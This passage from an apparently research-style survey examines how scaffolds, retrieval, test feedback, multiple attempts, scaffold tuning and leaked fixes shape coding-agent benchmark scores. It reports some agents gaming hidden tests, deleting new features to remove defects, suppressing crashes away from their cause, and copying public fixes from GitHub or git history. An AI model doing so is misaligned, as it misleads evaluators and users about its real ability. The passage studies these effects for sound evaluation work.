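They also affect the comparison between the models. On updating tests, Gemini leads Opus by 8.3 points in SWE-agent, but the two are practically level in their native scaffolds. Most of Gemini's lead comes from fewer harness failures, so the SWE-agent results alone could make it look much better at this work than it is.

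Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to some incompatibility between SWE-agent and the models, but they do not break down the causes. Some runs may have ended without a test because the budget ran out. Each task had a budget of about $3, and among test-writing tasks that stayed within it, Opus cost an average of $1.77 in SWE-agent and $0.88 in Claude Code.

*DCAS* (2026) reports a case with a clearer cause. The open model SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B resolved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode. The model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser could not read, so in most runs OpenCode found no actions to carry out.

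### Limits and mismatched software

Some scaffolds limit how long a command may run. mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds by default, so the model has to start a one-minute test suite in the background and check on it later. Strong models seem to manage this. Dan and colleagues recorded time that agents spent waiting for background jobs, but neither GLM-5.3 nor Kimi K3 scored significantly lower in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi or OpenCode, which have no such limit. A weaker model might conclude that the tests do not work.

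Limiting output length involves a trade-off. In the SWE-agent experiment, GPT-4 Turbo did worse when the viewer displayed only 30 lines, and worse still when it displayed the whole file. Limits on the number of steps can lower scores far more. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), the model SWE-agent-LM-32B had to write a missing method in Django, and scored 39.6 with a limit of ten steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75.

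An agent can also lose points when it and the grader use different software. The scaffolds Pi and OpenCode give the agent their own copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, but the grader uses a different copy. In 13 of Dan and colleagues' runs, the agent rebuilt a compiled module with the scaffold's copy, and the grader then crashed on that module. All 13 runs counted as failures.

The crashes were a small share of several thousand runs, but they affect one of the study's few clear results. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in Pi and 97.7% in OpenCode, the only statistically significant difference between scaffolds for either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Five of Kimi K3's runs crashed in Pi and two in OpenCode. If all seven had passed, the gap would have been about 1.2 points instead of 1.7. Dan and colleagues graded these runs in the agent's own container, where the rebuilt modules were still in place.

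### Models trained on one set of tools

Developers often train a coding model on records of agents working in a particular scaffold. Along with general programming, the model learns that scaffold's conventions, such as the names of the tools, the layout of a call, and what a result looks like. Some of these conventions are wrong in a different scaffold. For example, a model used to a shell that remembers its current directory may run commands in the wrong place in mini-SWE-agent.

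*DCAS* tested four open models of 30 to 32 billion parameters in four scaffolds. Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold it had not trained on. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% in OpenHands but 44.2% in Claude Code, and Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B scored 49.7% in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent has the simplest interface of the four, so using a simple common scaffold does not guarantee a neutral comparison.

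The Django experiment supports the same conclusion. Models fine-tuned for SWE-agent beat the original model when both worked in that scaffold. But when the researchers asked for the missing method directly, without a scaffold, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model no longer beat the original. At least part of its improvement therefore came from learning to work in SWE-agent.

Training on many tool formats may reduce the problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carried over well when one version was run in several scaffolds with the same tasks and sampling settings. The developers consider this consistent with the variety of tools in its training data, but it does not show that the variety caused the result. Zheng and colleagues still measured a range of 10 points for the same model across seven scaffolds. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, one of the models in *DCAS*, had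 also trained on several formats and still depended on the conventions it had learned, so variety alone does not seem to be enough.

### Telling a useful tool from a repaired fault

A tool adds to an agent's ability when it changes what the agent does during the run. SWE-agent's linter did this by catching a bad edit while the model could still correct it. Repairing a faulty adapter can raise a score by as much as a better tool does, but the repair only lets the score count ability that the agent had already shown.

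Grading the same finished work again is the clearest way to tell whether points were lost because of the grading or the agent's work. After Dan and colleagues repaired the SWE-Bench Pro grader, a patch that had failed could pass unchanged, so the fault was entirely in the grading. The cause is harder to establish if an evaluator has to rerun the agent to recover the points. Zheng and colleagues' full adapter is a mixed case because it both exported patches reliably and let the model work on the files directly. Counts of patches that did not apply, calls that the scaffold could not read and runs that produced nothing can at least help narrow down the cause.

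Whether a fault should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison of models should exclude it as far as possible, because a wrong line count does not make a model that writes a correct fix any worse at programming. Someone choosing a product needs to know whether the fault would occur in everyday use. Customers who let OpenClaw edit their files never need it to write a diff for a benchmark, so the 19.3% is a poor measure of its value to them. But someone who runs SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B in OpenCode would get the same unreadable tool calls the researchers got, so 8.4% is a fair score for that user.

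## File-level and repository-wide context

Before a model can fix a fault, it has to see the code that contains it. According to Jimenez and colleagues, a SWE-bench repository has on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code outside its tests, while the reference fix edits 1.7 files. So much code rarely fits in a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the model sees only a selection. The score depends partly on who makes that selection:

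| What the model gets | Who finds the code | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| One file | The evaluator or the user | Repair within that file |
| Files from a retriever | A search program, before the model starts | The program's search and the model's repair |
| The files that the reference fix edits (oracle retrieval) | The evaluator, who looks them up in the answer | Repair alone |
| The whole repository | The model, through its tools | The model's search and repair |

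One file would be enough context for the Django login task described earlier, because the whole fix goes into `backends.py`. A fix that spans several files needs more context, and an agent in a real repository usually has to work out whether the fix involves one file or several.

### How agents and retrievers find code

BM25, the standard keyword method, uses the issue as a query and scores each file by the words it shares with the issue. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less than the last, and a correction keeps long files from scoring high just because of their length. The retriever then adds the highest-scoring files to the prompt until it reaches a limit.

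Retrieving more files finds more of the ones that need editing but also brings in far more irrelevant ones. In *SWE-Tester* (2026), the top BM25 result recovered 43.6% of the files to edit. The top 30 recovered 87.7%, but only 3.4% of the retrieved files were relevant. *SWE-Fixer* (2025) therefore uses BM25 only to pick 30 candidates. A trained model then chooses among them using outlines that show mainly class headers and function signatures.

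Embedding search can find text that shares few words with the issue. It splits the files into chunks, and a neural network called an encoder turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The encoder does the same for the issue, and the search returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the issue's.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one change to the data library pandas to show how much a query's wording affects file rankings. When the query described the behaviour in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding search ranked it seventh. When the query was the developer's original title, which contained "DOC" and "docs", BM25 ranked a documentation file first and the right file eighth, while the embedding search ranked the right file first.

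A structural index also records how the parts of a program are connected. A parser extracts the functions, their names and the calls between them from every source file. The agent can then look up which functions call a given function and follow the chain of calls into files that share no vocabulary with the issue.

A model can explore a repository through a shell without any preparation. It lists directories, searches for a name with `grep`, opens a promising file and searches for other names that appear there. *RepoNav* (2026) points out that snippet search returns only a flat list of fragments, while a shell gives access to everything but leaves the model to infer the structure from command output.

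Embedding search often beats BM25 in published tests, but Xue and colleagues attribute much of its lead to how the tests are set up. On 472 SWE-bench Verified issues, embedding search led by 0.121 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, but by only 0.034 when BM25 indexed whole files instead of chunks. BM25 moved ahead when a language model added likely identifiers to the query before the search, which is roughly what an agent does when it chooses its own search terms.

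That may be why the search tool mattered little when an agent was in control. Xue and colleagues gave SWE-agent a plain shell, a keyword index or an embedding index on 96 tasks. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about four percentage points between tools. On 30 of those tasks, the share ranged from 3% to 30% across four set-ups that used three different models. They did not test the patches, so these figures show how often the agent edited the right files but not whether its edits worked.

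### BM25 and oracle files in the original SWE-bench

The first SWE-bench experiments had no agent loop, so the model saw only the repository code that the retriever put into the prompt. Jimenez and colleagues chose BM25 because they considered embedding methods ill-suited to such long queries and documents. They tried three limits on the amount of retrieved text. They measured recall as the average share of the files changed by the reference fix that BM25 included.

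| Limit on retrieved text | BM25 recall | Claude 2 resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 1.22% |

With a 27,000-token context limit, BM25 retrieved every file that the fix edits in about 40% of tasks and none of them in almost half. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of tasks when given exactly the files that the fix edits (the "oracle" files), and 5.9% when it saw only the edited lines of those files and 15 lines on either side.

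Giving models more text raised recall but lowered the resolve rate. Jimenez and colleagues attributed this to models getting lost in irrelevant code. Models have improved a lot since 2023, but a retriever with higher recall can still lead to fewer fixes. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified with 12 code excerpts per task and no tools. With at most one excerpt per file, the prompt included a file that needed editing in 87.8% of tasks, and the model resolved 39.2% of tasks. Without that limit, the prompt included such a file in only 80.6% of tasks, but the model resolved 46.8%. The prompts now covered fewer files in more depth, so they contained more of the lines that needed changing.

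The advantage of depth reversed with BM25 as the retriever (37.2% with the rule, 34.0% without) and disappeared when an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 received the same excerpts but could open any file (65.9% with the rule, 64.5% without). The change of model complicates the second comparison, but the result makes sense because an agent that can open files can look beyond a poor first selection.

### Why an oracle score cannot stand beside a search score

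Suppose that a retriever finds the right code for a share p of the tasks. The resolve rate is then

resolve rate = p × (success when found) + (1 − p) × (success when missed)

In Adkins and Trapaidze's runs with one excerpt per file, the right file was in the prompt for 437 of 497 graded tasks, and the model resolved 43% of those. It resolved 15% of the other 60, presumably by making the fix elsewhere or by remembering the code. Together these give an overall rate of 39%. Oracle retrieval always puts the right file in the prompt, so the score depends only on the first of these rates and not on search.

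In a hypothetical comparison, model A fixes 60% of tasks when it has the right files and none when it doesn't. Its search finds the right files for 70% of tasks, so it scores 42% with search. Model B fixes 50% of tasks when it is given the right files (oracle retrieval). A table that lists the two scores side by side puts model B eight points ahead, even though it is worse at repair and nobody has tested its search.

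Oracle files also make the repair itself easier, because they remove distracting code and reveal how many files to change. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) calls results obtained with oracle files "ceilings, not deployable policies".

An oracle score is only an approximate ceiling. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the true fault locations to three repair systems running DeepSeek-V3 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Agentless went from 84 solved tasks to 121, KGCompass from 88 to 129 and ExpeRepair from 98 to 117. But the systems also failed 9, 13 and 24 tasks, respectively, that they had solved without the locations. The gain also depended heavily on the surrounding prompt. In a shared prompt wrapper, the true locations added 1.3 points for Agentless and 33.3 for KGCompass, so oracle scores are comparable only if the prompts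 match too.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of operating-system kernel crashes, mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro scored lower when told which files the developers had changed. It stopped 69.4% of the crashes with this hint and 75.0% without it. However, the share of patches equivalent to the developers' own was higher with the hint, at 17.2% compared with 15.3%. Without the hint, the agent more often suppressed a crash somewhere other than its cause, and those patches still passed the crash test.

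Agents that explore a repository already find many of the right files, which limits how much an oracle that supplies the location can improve their results. In Li, Jin and colleagues' *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), an agent asked to name the places to edit identified 74.9% of the correct files but only 48.2% of the correct lines. Supplying the correct location raised success on every benchmark tested, but by much less than supplying the tests that reproduce the fault.

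### A structural index inside one agent

The cleanest way to measure a retrieval tool's effect is to run the same agent with and without it. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) does this with SuperCoder, a scaffold with a structural index. The index combines embeddings, keywords and a graph of function calls, and the agent uses it through two tools. In one condition, the researchers removed only those two tools, leaving `grep` and everything else in place. They also ran OpenCode, which has no index and searches with text-matching commands.

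All three ran Claude Opus 4.7, three times per task, on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python from SWE-PolyBench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Each run had a 30-minute limit.

| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| A correct file among the first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Model turns per task | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
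| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The second row measures localisation, or how well the agent finds the place to edit. It includes only files that the agent searched for, read or edited. Including files that merely appeared in a list of results from the index would give SuperCoder credit for files that its agent never opened.

Bhola and colleagues averaged each task's three runs and compared the averages in pairs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The index added 7.9 points (p = 0.003) on the 80 tasks that remained after exclusions for leaked solutions and technical failures. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The researchers ran ten such tests without correcting for their number, but even the strictest common correction raises this p-value only to 0.03. The lead over OpenCode was 6.0 points on 78 tasks (p = 0.087), which could plausibly be chance.

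Localisation improved by 40 points, but the resolve rate improved by only eight. Opening the right file first doesn't guarantee a good fix, and an agent that opens it sixth can still fix the fault even though the localisation figure counts this as a miss. The gap was widest in Python, where the index raised localisation from 42.4% to 82.9% but the resolve rate only from 45.5% to 47.6%. In Go, the resolve rate rose from 29.9% to 47.1%. Each language group has only about 30 tasks, so this difference between languages is weak evidence.

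Without its index, SuperCoder was much worse at finding files than OpenCode was with ordinary text search, perhaps because its developers designed it around the index. An index might therefore add less to a scaffold that already searches well. The researchers work for SuperAGI, which makes SuperCoder. Outsiders cannot rebuild the index because the service behind it is not public, but they can check the analysis because the researchers released their results and a list of every excluded run.

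### What stays in the context window

As an agent explores a repository, the files, search results and test logs in its conversation can fill the context window. Many scaffolds use compaction to free space by shortening or summarising earlier steps. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that this can remove important details, which the agent then has to look up again.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) measured how much the handling of earlier conversation content can matter when the context window is limited. Lewis ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two configurations of Yuj, a scaffold Lewis built. The control kept the full conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted in the window. The other configuration began shortening old tool results when the prompt reached half the window. It kept the newest four results in full and only the beginning and end of older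 ones, with tighter length limits as they aged.

The second configuration also warned the model when it repeated itself and corrected or blocked a few troublesome commands. The experiment therefore tests a package, and it cannot show how much of the gain came from shortening old results. Both configurations had 480 seconds per attempt on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Context window | Solved by control | Solved with the package | Solved only by control | Solved only with the package |
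|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

A small context window enlarges the effect because the control stops when the window is full. A few large files can fill 20,480 tokens before the model makes its first edit, leaving the control with no patch or an unfinished one. The other configuration frees space and keeps working. It took 6,517 model turns in total, compared with 3,280 for the control, so much of its advantage came from being able to continue. With a window of 262,144 tokens, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, and the advantage disappeared.

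A larger context window helped more than better use of a small one. The control solved 102 tasks in the largest window, while the full package solved 72 in the smallest. Lewis tested the three window sizes one after another rather than in a single experiment, so comparisons between sizes are rougher than comparisons within one size.

With the smallest window, the same package also helped three other open models, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53. The result on FeatureBench, a benchmark of new features, did not fit the pattern. The average share of target tests that the agent repaired rose from 23.9% to 30.7% even in the largest window, though both configurations fully solved five tasks. Lewis ran each task once per configuration, so the study does not measure how much the results would vary between runs. The control is also easy to beat, because it stopped where a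 scaffold with ordinary compaction would have continued.

In other tests, too, compaction mattered mainly when context space was short. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports a gain of 12 points on long SWE-bench Verified sessions in a tight context window. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored 73.9% on SWE-bench Verified with its full window and 73.3% when compaction began at 32,000 tokens. The method of shortening the context may matter less than expected. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared hiding old tool output with asking a model to summarise it. Both usually cut costs by more than half, neither significantly lowered the solve rate, and the summaries were not consistently better.

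### When retrieval belongs to the test

Retrieval is part of the ability being tested when every system starts from the same issue and repository and has to find the relevant code itself. It is an unfair advantage when one system receives information taken from the answer, or when one system has a better search tool and its score is credited to the model alone.

When comparing two models, both should have the same search tools and context window. If only one has SuperCoder's index, the 7.9 points that the index added could be mistaken for a difference between the models. With the same tools, differences in how well the models search count as differences in ability, since choosing what to look for is part of programming. Some of that ability may be memory, because a model trained on Django's code may be able to find the login code without searching.

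In a comparison of scaffolds, the scaffold should get credit for the index, because finding code is part of a scaffold's job. A product should get credit too, provided that customers get the index the evaluator used and work with a similar context window. Lewis's result at 20,480 tokens is useful to someone running a small model on limited hardware, but it provides little evidence about a service with a context window ten times as large.

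Oracle files belong in these comparisons only if every system gets them, and the score then measures repair without search. That score is still useful to a developer who already knows where the fault is and adds the right files in Aider, because that developer cares mostly about the repair.

Evaluators can measure how much search contributes by varying it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) proposes keeping the model, scaffold and budgets fixed and changing only the code that the agent sees at the start, which can be nothing, random files, search results or the oracle files. Hidden tests then show how each starting point affects the agent's success. *ContextBench* (2026) measures retrieval more directly. Experts marked the relevant code for 1,136 tasks, so evaluators can check what an agent found separately from whether its patch passed.

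## Test feedback and repeated attempts

After an agent changes code, it needs a way to tell whether the change works. Evaluators differ in what they let an agent check and how many attempts they allow. Allowing more checks or more attempts can raise the resolve rate even when the model stays the same.

### Levels of feedback

| Feedback | What the agent learns | Ordinary engineering? |
|---|---|---|
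| None | Nothing beyond the issue and the code | Rare in practice |
| Compiler errors | Whether the code builds | Yes |
| The repository's existing tests | Whether the change broke something that worked | Yes |
| Tests the agent writes | Whether the code does what the agent thinks the issue asks | Yes |
| An external checker | Which rules the change violates, and where | Yes, if users have the checker too |
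| Pass or fail from the grader | Whether the attempt counts as solved | No, it reveals part of the answer |
| The hidden tests | Exactly what the grader will check | No, unless users supply such tests |

The original single-prompt SWE-bench experiments gave models no feedback. Agents with a shell can usually build the code and run the repository's own tests. These include most of the pass-to-pass tests used in grading, but not the fail-to-pass tests, which check the fix itself.

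An agent can try to fill that gap by writing a test from the issue text, but the test may be wrong if the agent misreads the issue. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of test quality with TDFlow, a scaffold that proposes a patch, runs a set of tests, debugs each failure and tries again. With GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, TDFlow solved 68.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests and 94.3% when the researchers supplied the hidden tests. They could not run 45 of the 500 tasks.

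TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks for which every generated test was valid, meaning that it failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it. Those tasks may have been easier, but hidden tests seem to help mainly by specifying the requirement exactly. Three engineers inspected the runs with hidden tests and found only three runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the patch gamed the tests.

If an agent can see the hidden tests, its score is not comparable with an ordinary benchmark score. The score is still a fair measure of how well the agent would serve a developer who writes tests first and asks it to make them pass, which is the use Han and colleagues propose.

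Even a bare pass or fail from the grader can raise an agent's score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave three models five successive attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the models received the grader's verdict after each attempt, at least one attempt passed on 87.1% of tasks, compared with 67.6% for a single attempt. When they had only a summary of their previous attempt, the last attempt passed on 69.3% of tasks, compared with 68.2% for a single attempt. The verdict helps because the model can use it to revise its work and the evaluator can use it to keep an attempt that passed.

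### Testing after the last edit

Dan and colleagues studied how agents used ordinary feedback in runs of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on SWE-Bench Pro V2. For all three models, runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with scaffold, language and run length held constant. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them raises a high success rate only a little. For example, a 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1, and doubling those odds to 18 to 1 raises the rate to 94.7%.

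This is an association, because the agents chose when to test. If an agent stops once its tests pass, nearly all its successful runs will end with a test. On a harder task, the same agent may keep editing until its time runs out, leaving the last edit untested. The final test would then be a sign of success rather than its cause. The researchers did not hold task difficulty constant, although outcomes depended heavily on the task.

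An experiment can show whether testing causes success only if it changes nothing except how much agents test. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They ran four models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with a prompt that either required at least one new test file or forbade new test files. They compared the results with public runs that used the standard prompt.

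| Model | New instruction | Solved with standard prompt | Solved with new prompt | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

The models often complied. GPT-5.2, for example, went from writing test files on 2.4% of tasks to writing them on nearly all. None of the four differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, though the confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. All the agents could still run existing tests and quick checks from the command line, so the experiment is about writing test files, not testing as a whole. The experiment doesn't contradict the SWE-Bench Pro V2 result, but it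 gives reason to doubt that simply telling an agent to write more tests would double its odds of solving a task.

### A cheaper model with a checker

An external checker can supply information that an agent could not easily work out from the code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested this with CodeAssure, a commercial tool that checks changes against a project's own rules. The study planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests across ten open-source projects, and used five more pull requests without defects as controls. Typical defects were a forbidden dependency between two parts of a program and a new command without its required test.

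Three Claude models worked on each pull request in Claude Code, five times alone and five times with the checker. The agents working alone had to review the change and fix any problems. The agents with the checker received the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. They could have a second session if problems remained. None of the agents could compile code or run tests. A run counted as successful only if it removed every planted defect, kept the new feature and left code that compiled.

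| Model | Success alone | Success with checker | Cost per change, alone | Cost per change, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Sonnet 5.5 with the checker had a success rate of 90%, twice the 45% of the larger Fable 5.1 working alone, at about a fifth of the cost. Nearly all of the difference in success rate comes from the unequal feedback. The checker added 43 to 48 points to each model's score, and with equal feedback the two models are within three points of each other. The 90% and 45% scores are therefore not evidence that Sonnet is a much better model for this work.

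The checker mostly supplied knowledge of the rules. When a defect was visible in the code, such as calls that still used a function's old name, the models repaired it without the checker in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. For architecture rules, they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without the checker and 35 to 45 with it. These counts were taken before checking that the code compiled. General advice helped much less. With review comments from GitHub Copilot, Sonnet stayed at 46% and Haiku reached 32%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

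The checker also warned agents when they removed a defect by deleting the new feature. Fable did this in 44 of its 125 runs without the checker. With the checker, Sonnet did it in 2 runs, but in 29 when Wynter turned the warning off. Incomplete feedback could make repairs worse. In one pull request, the checker reported only one of four broken calls, and Haiku fixed just that call in four of five runs. Without the checker, Haiku had repaired the whole defect every time.

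Compiler errors would also have helped. Across the whole study, 50 of the 851 repairs that passed the first automatic check did not compile, and all 50 were in Rust or C++.

The checker's benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. It already had the types of rules that the planted defects broke, and Wynter works for the company that sells it. The two groups also had different instructions, and only the agents with the checker could have a second session, so the checker's findings may not account for the whole gain. But even a quarter of the gain would exceed the difference between Sonnet and Fable under equal feedback.

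### What pass@1 and pass@k measure

Pass@1 is the success rate when an agent submits one attempt per task. Evaluators often run each task several times and average the results, which makes the estimate more precise without giving the agent an extra chance.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the usual estimate for that task is

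pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one passes. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all tasks.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task and two pass. The estimated pass@1 is 1 − C(3, 1)/C(5, 1) = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Three attempts can be chosen from the five in ten ways, and only one of those choices contains only failures. The estimated pass@3 is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

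An estimate for a single task is rough. If the agent's true success rate were exactly 40%, three new independent attempts would include at least one success 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time, not the estimated 90%. The formula overestimates for some sets of five attempts and underestimates for others, but it is right on average, which is why evaluators use it across many tasks.

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts solves the task. On a benchmark, the grader identifies the correct attempt. A developer with three different patches and no hidden tests has to choose among them, and pass@k doesn't measure whether they could recognise the correct patch.

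### Choosing among attempts

Some systems make several attempts and submit only one. Their expected score is pass@1 if they choose at random, and their score is pass@k if they always choose a correct patch when there is one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports both scores for 16 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified. One Qwen3 model scored 22.6% with random choice and 51.4% with perfect choice, and another scored 39.6% and 65.6%.

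Practical selection methods usually score between these limits. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) ranks patches first by how many existing tests they pass, then by their results on tests the model generated to reproduce the fault. In one experiment with 32 attempts, pass@k was 57.7%, and the selected patches scored 15.6 points lower.

Other systems choose among attempts with a scoring model, which rates each patch without access to the hidden tests. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three scoring models on attempts by the same coding model. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified was 55.0% with one attempt. With eight attempts, it rose to 68.2% with the best scoring model but only to 59.4% and 59.6% with the other two. A multi-attempt score therefore depends on the scoring model as well as the coding model.

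Anthropic reported both single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 77.2% with single attempts, averaged over ten trials, using a prompt that asked it to write its own tests first. It scored 82% with several parallel attempts. According to R&D World, Anthropic discarded patches that broke visible tests, then used an internal scoring model to select from the rest.

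The 82% is a legitimate result for that larger system, since the selection did not use the hidden tests. But only the 77.2% is comparable to another model's single-attempt score. A model that scored 80% with one attempt would be ahead of Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% but behind its 82%. The larger system also uses more computation, and a customer without the internal scoring model could not reproduce it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also had their three models make five independent attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. When the models selected their own best attempts, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Selecting with the grader's hidden tests raised it from 67.6% to 82.0%, so most of this second gain came from access to the grader.

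That 82.0% is pass@5, but the paper also lists it under pass@1 because the method returns one final answer per task. A score labelled pass@1 may therefore come from more than one attempt. Han and colleagues also report a score from multiple attempts, labelled only "pass rate". In their test on SWE-bench Lite, the scaffold Agentless reached 61.0% after generating up to 40 patches per task and running them all against the hidden tests.

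### Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks

Developers can also use the grader's results between runs to improve the scaffold. The scaffold's design then depends on the tasks used to evaluate it, even if the agent makes only one attempt per task and never sees a hidden test during the final run.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. A coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of all earlier scaffolds and proposes new ones. The software tests these, saves the results and repeats. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds.

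Zheng and colleagues applied Meta-Harness to GenericAgent, one of the scaffolds in Claw-SWE-Bench. They followed the original paper's procedure and used the same tasks to develop and score the scaffold.

| Base model | GenericAgent | After Meta-Harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 45.1% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 74.9% | 3.4 |

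The researchers warn that these gains did not come from a fair comparison, because Meta-Harness had feedback from the evaluation tasks. Even with that feedback, the evolved scaffold ranked sixth of seven with every model, ahead only of the GenericAgent version it started from.

Gains from tuning a scaffold on a benchmark and keeping the highest-scoring version can be misleading. The tuned scaffold may contain instructions that suit these particular tasks and help little elsewhere. Picking the highest score also favors lucky runs. If 60 scaffolds were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer would score about 4.6 points above its true level. Rerunning it on the same tasks would remove the luck, but not the fit to those tasks.

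Lee and colleagues defend tuning and scoring on the same 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams already tune their scaffolds on it by hand. They also searched the evolved scaffolds for text copied from specific tasks. That search can catch a copied file name, but not a rule that looks general and happens to suit the benchmark. Their point about other teams is fair, so scores for hand-built scaffolds may have the same bias.

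It is a better test to score a scaffold on tasks that were not used to tune it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used a different evolution method on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best scaffold on another ten and scored it on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after tuning. When they tuned and scored on all 89 tasks, the single-attempt score rose by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain that could disappear on held-out tasks. With only 34 tasks, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

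*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that, across 11 models and three evolution methods, gains on the tuning tasks often did not carry over to new ones. Its method also separates out gains that come only from using more computation.

Automatic tuning can still produce real improvements. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Lee and colleagues developed a scaffold on one set of problems and tested it on 200 others. The scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models.

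*HarnessCompass* (2026) uses the same kind of separation for coding. It tunes on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and scores on the other 450. A random split puts tasks from the same repositories in both sets, so this tests whether a gain carries over to new issues, but not whether it carries over to unfamiliar projects.

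## Internet access and leaked solutions

Most coding benchmarks use bugs whose fixes are already public. An agent with internet access may be able to look up the fix instead of working it out, and sometimes the repository in its container also includes the fix. A copied fix passes the hidden tests just as an original one does, so both count toward the resolve rate.

In the Django login task, the answer is the two lines that the maintainers added to `backends.py`. Anyone can read them in the pull request on GitHub, in the current version of the file or in later releases of Django. The repository's history may also contain them, because Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, stores every committed version of the files. An evaluator prepares a task by resetting the files to the commit before the fix, but this does not delete the later commits. Unless the evaluator removes them, an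 agent can read the fix with an ordinary Git command and no internet connection.

### Documentation and answers

Looking things up is a normal part of programming. An agent that reads Django's documentation on login backends still has to find the fault and write the fix, whereas an agent that opens the pull request that fixed the fault can skip both steps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it "solution contamination" when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution.

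Agents can use the same internet access to install software and to find leaked solutions. NIST explains that CAISI left the network open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software a task required. Some agents also used it to read newer versions of the code on GitHub or to install newer versions with a package manager.

Repository history is just as hard to classify. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous content from web pages. The agent suspected that an old fault had returned, searched the history for a related issue and found a commit with exactly the change it needed. A maintainer would be right to look there, but if a fault has been fixed before, even a commit older than the task may contain the answer.

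### How often agents retrieved the fix

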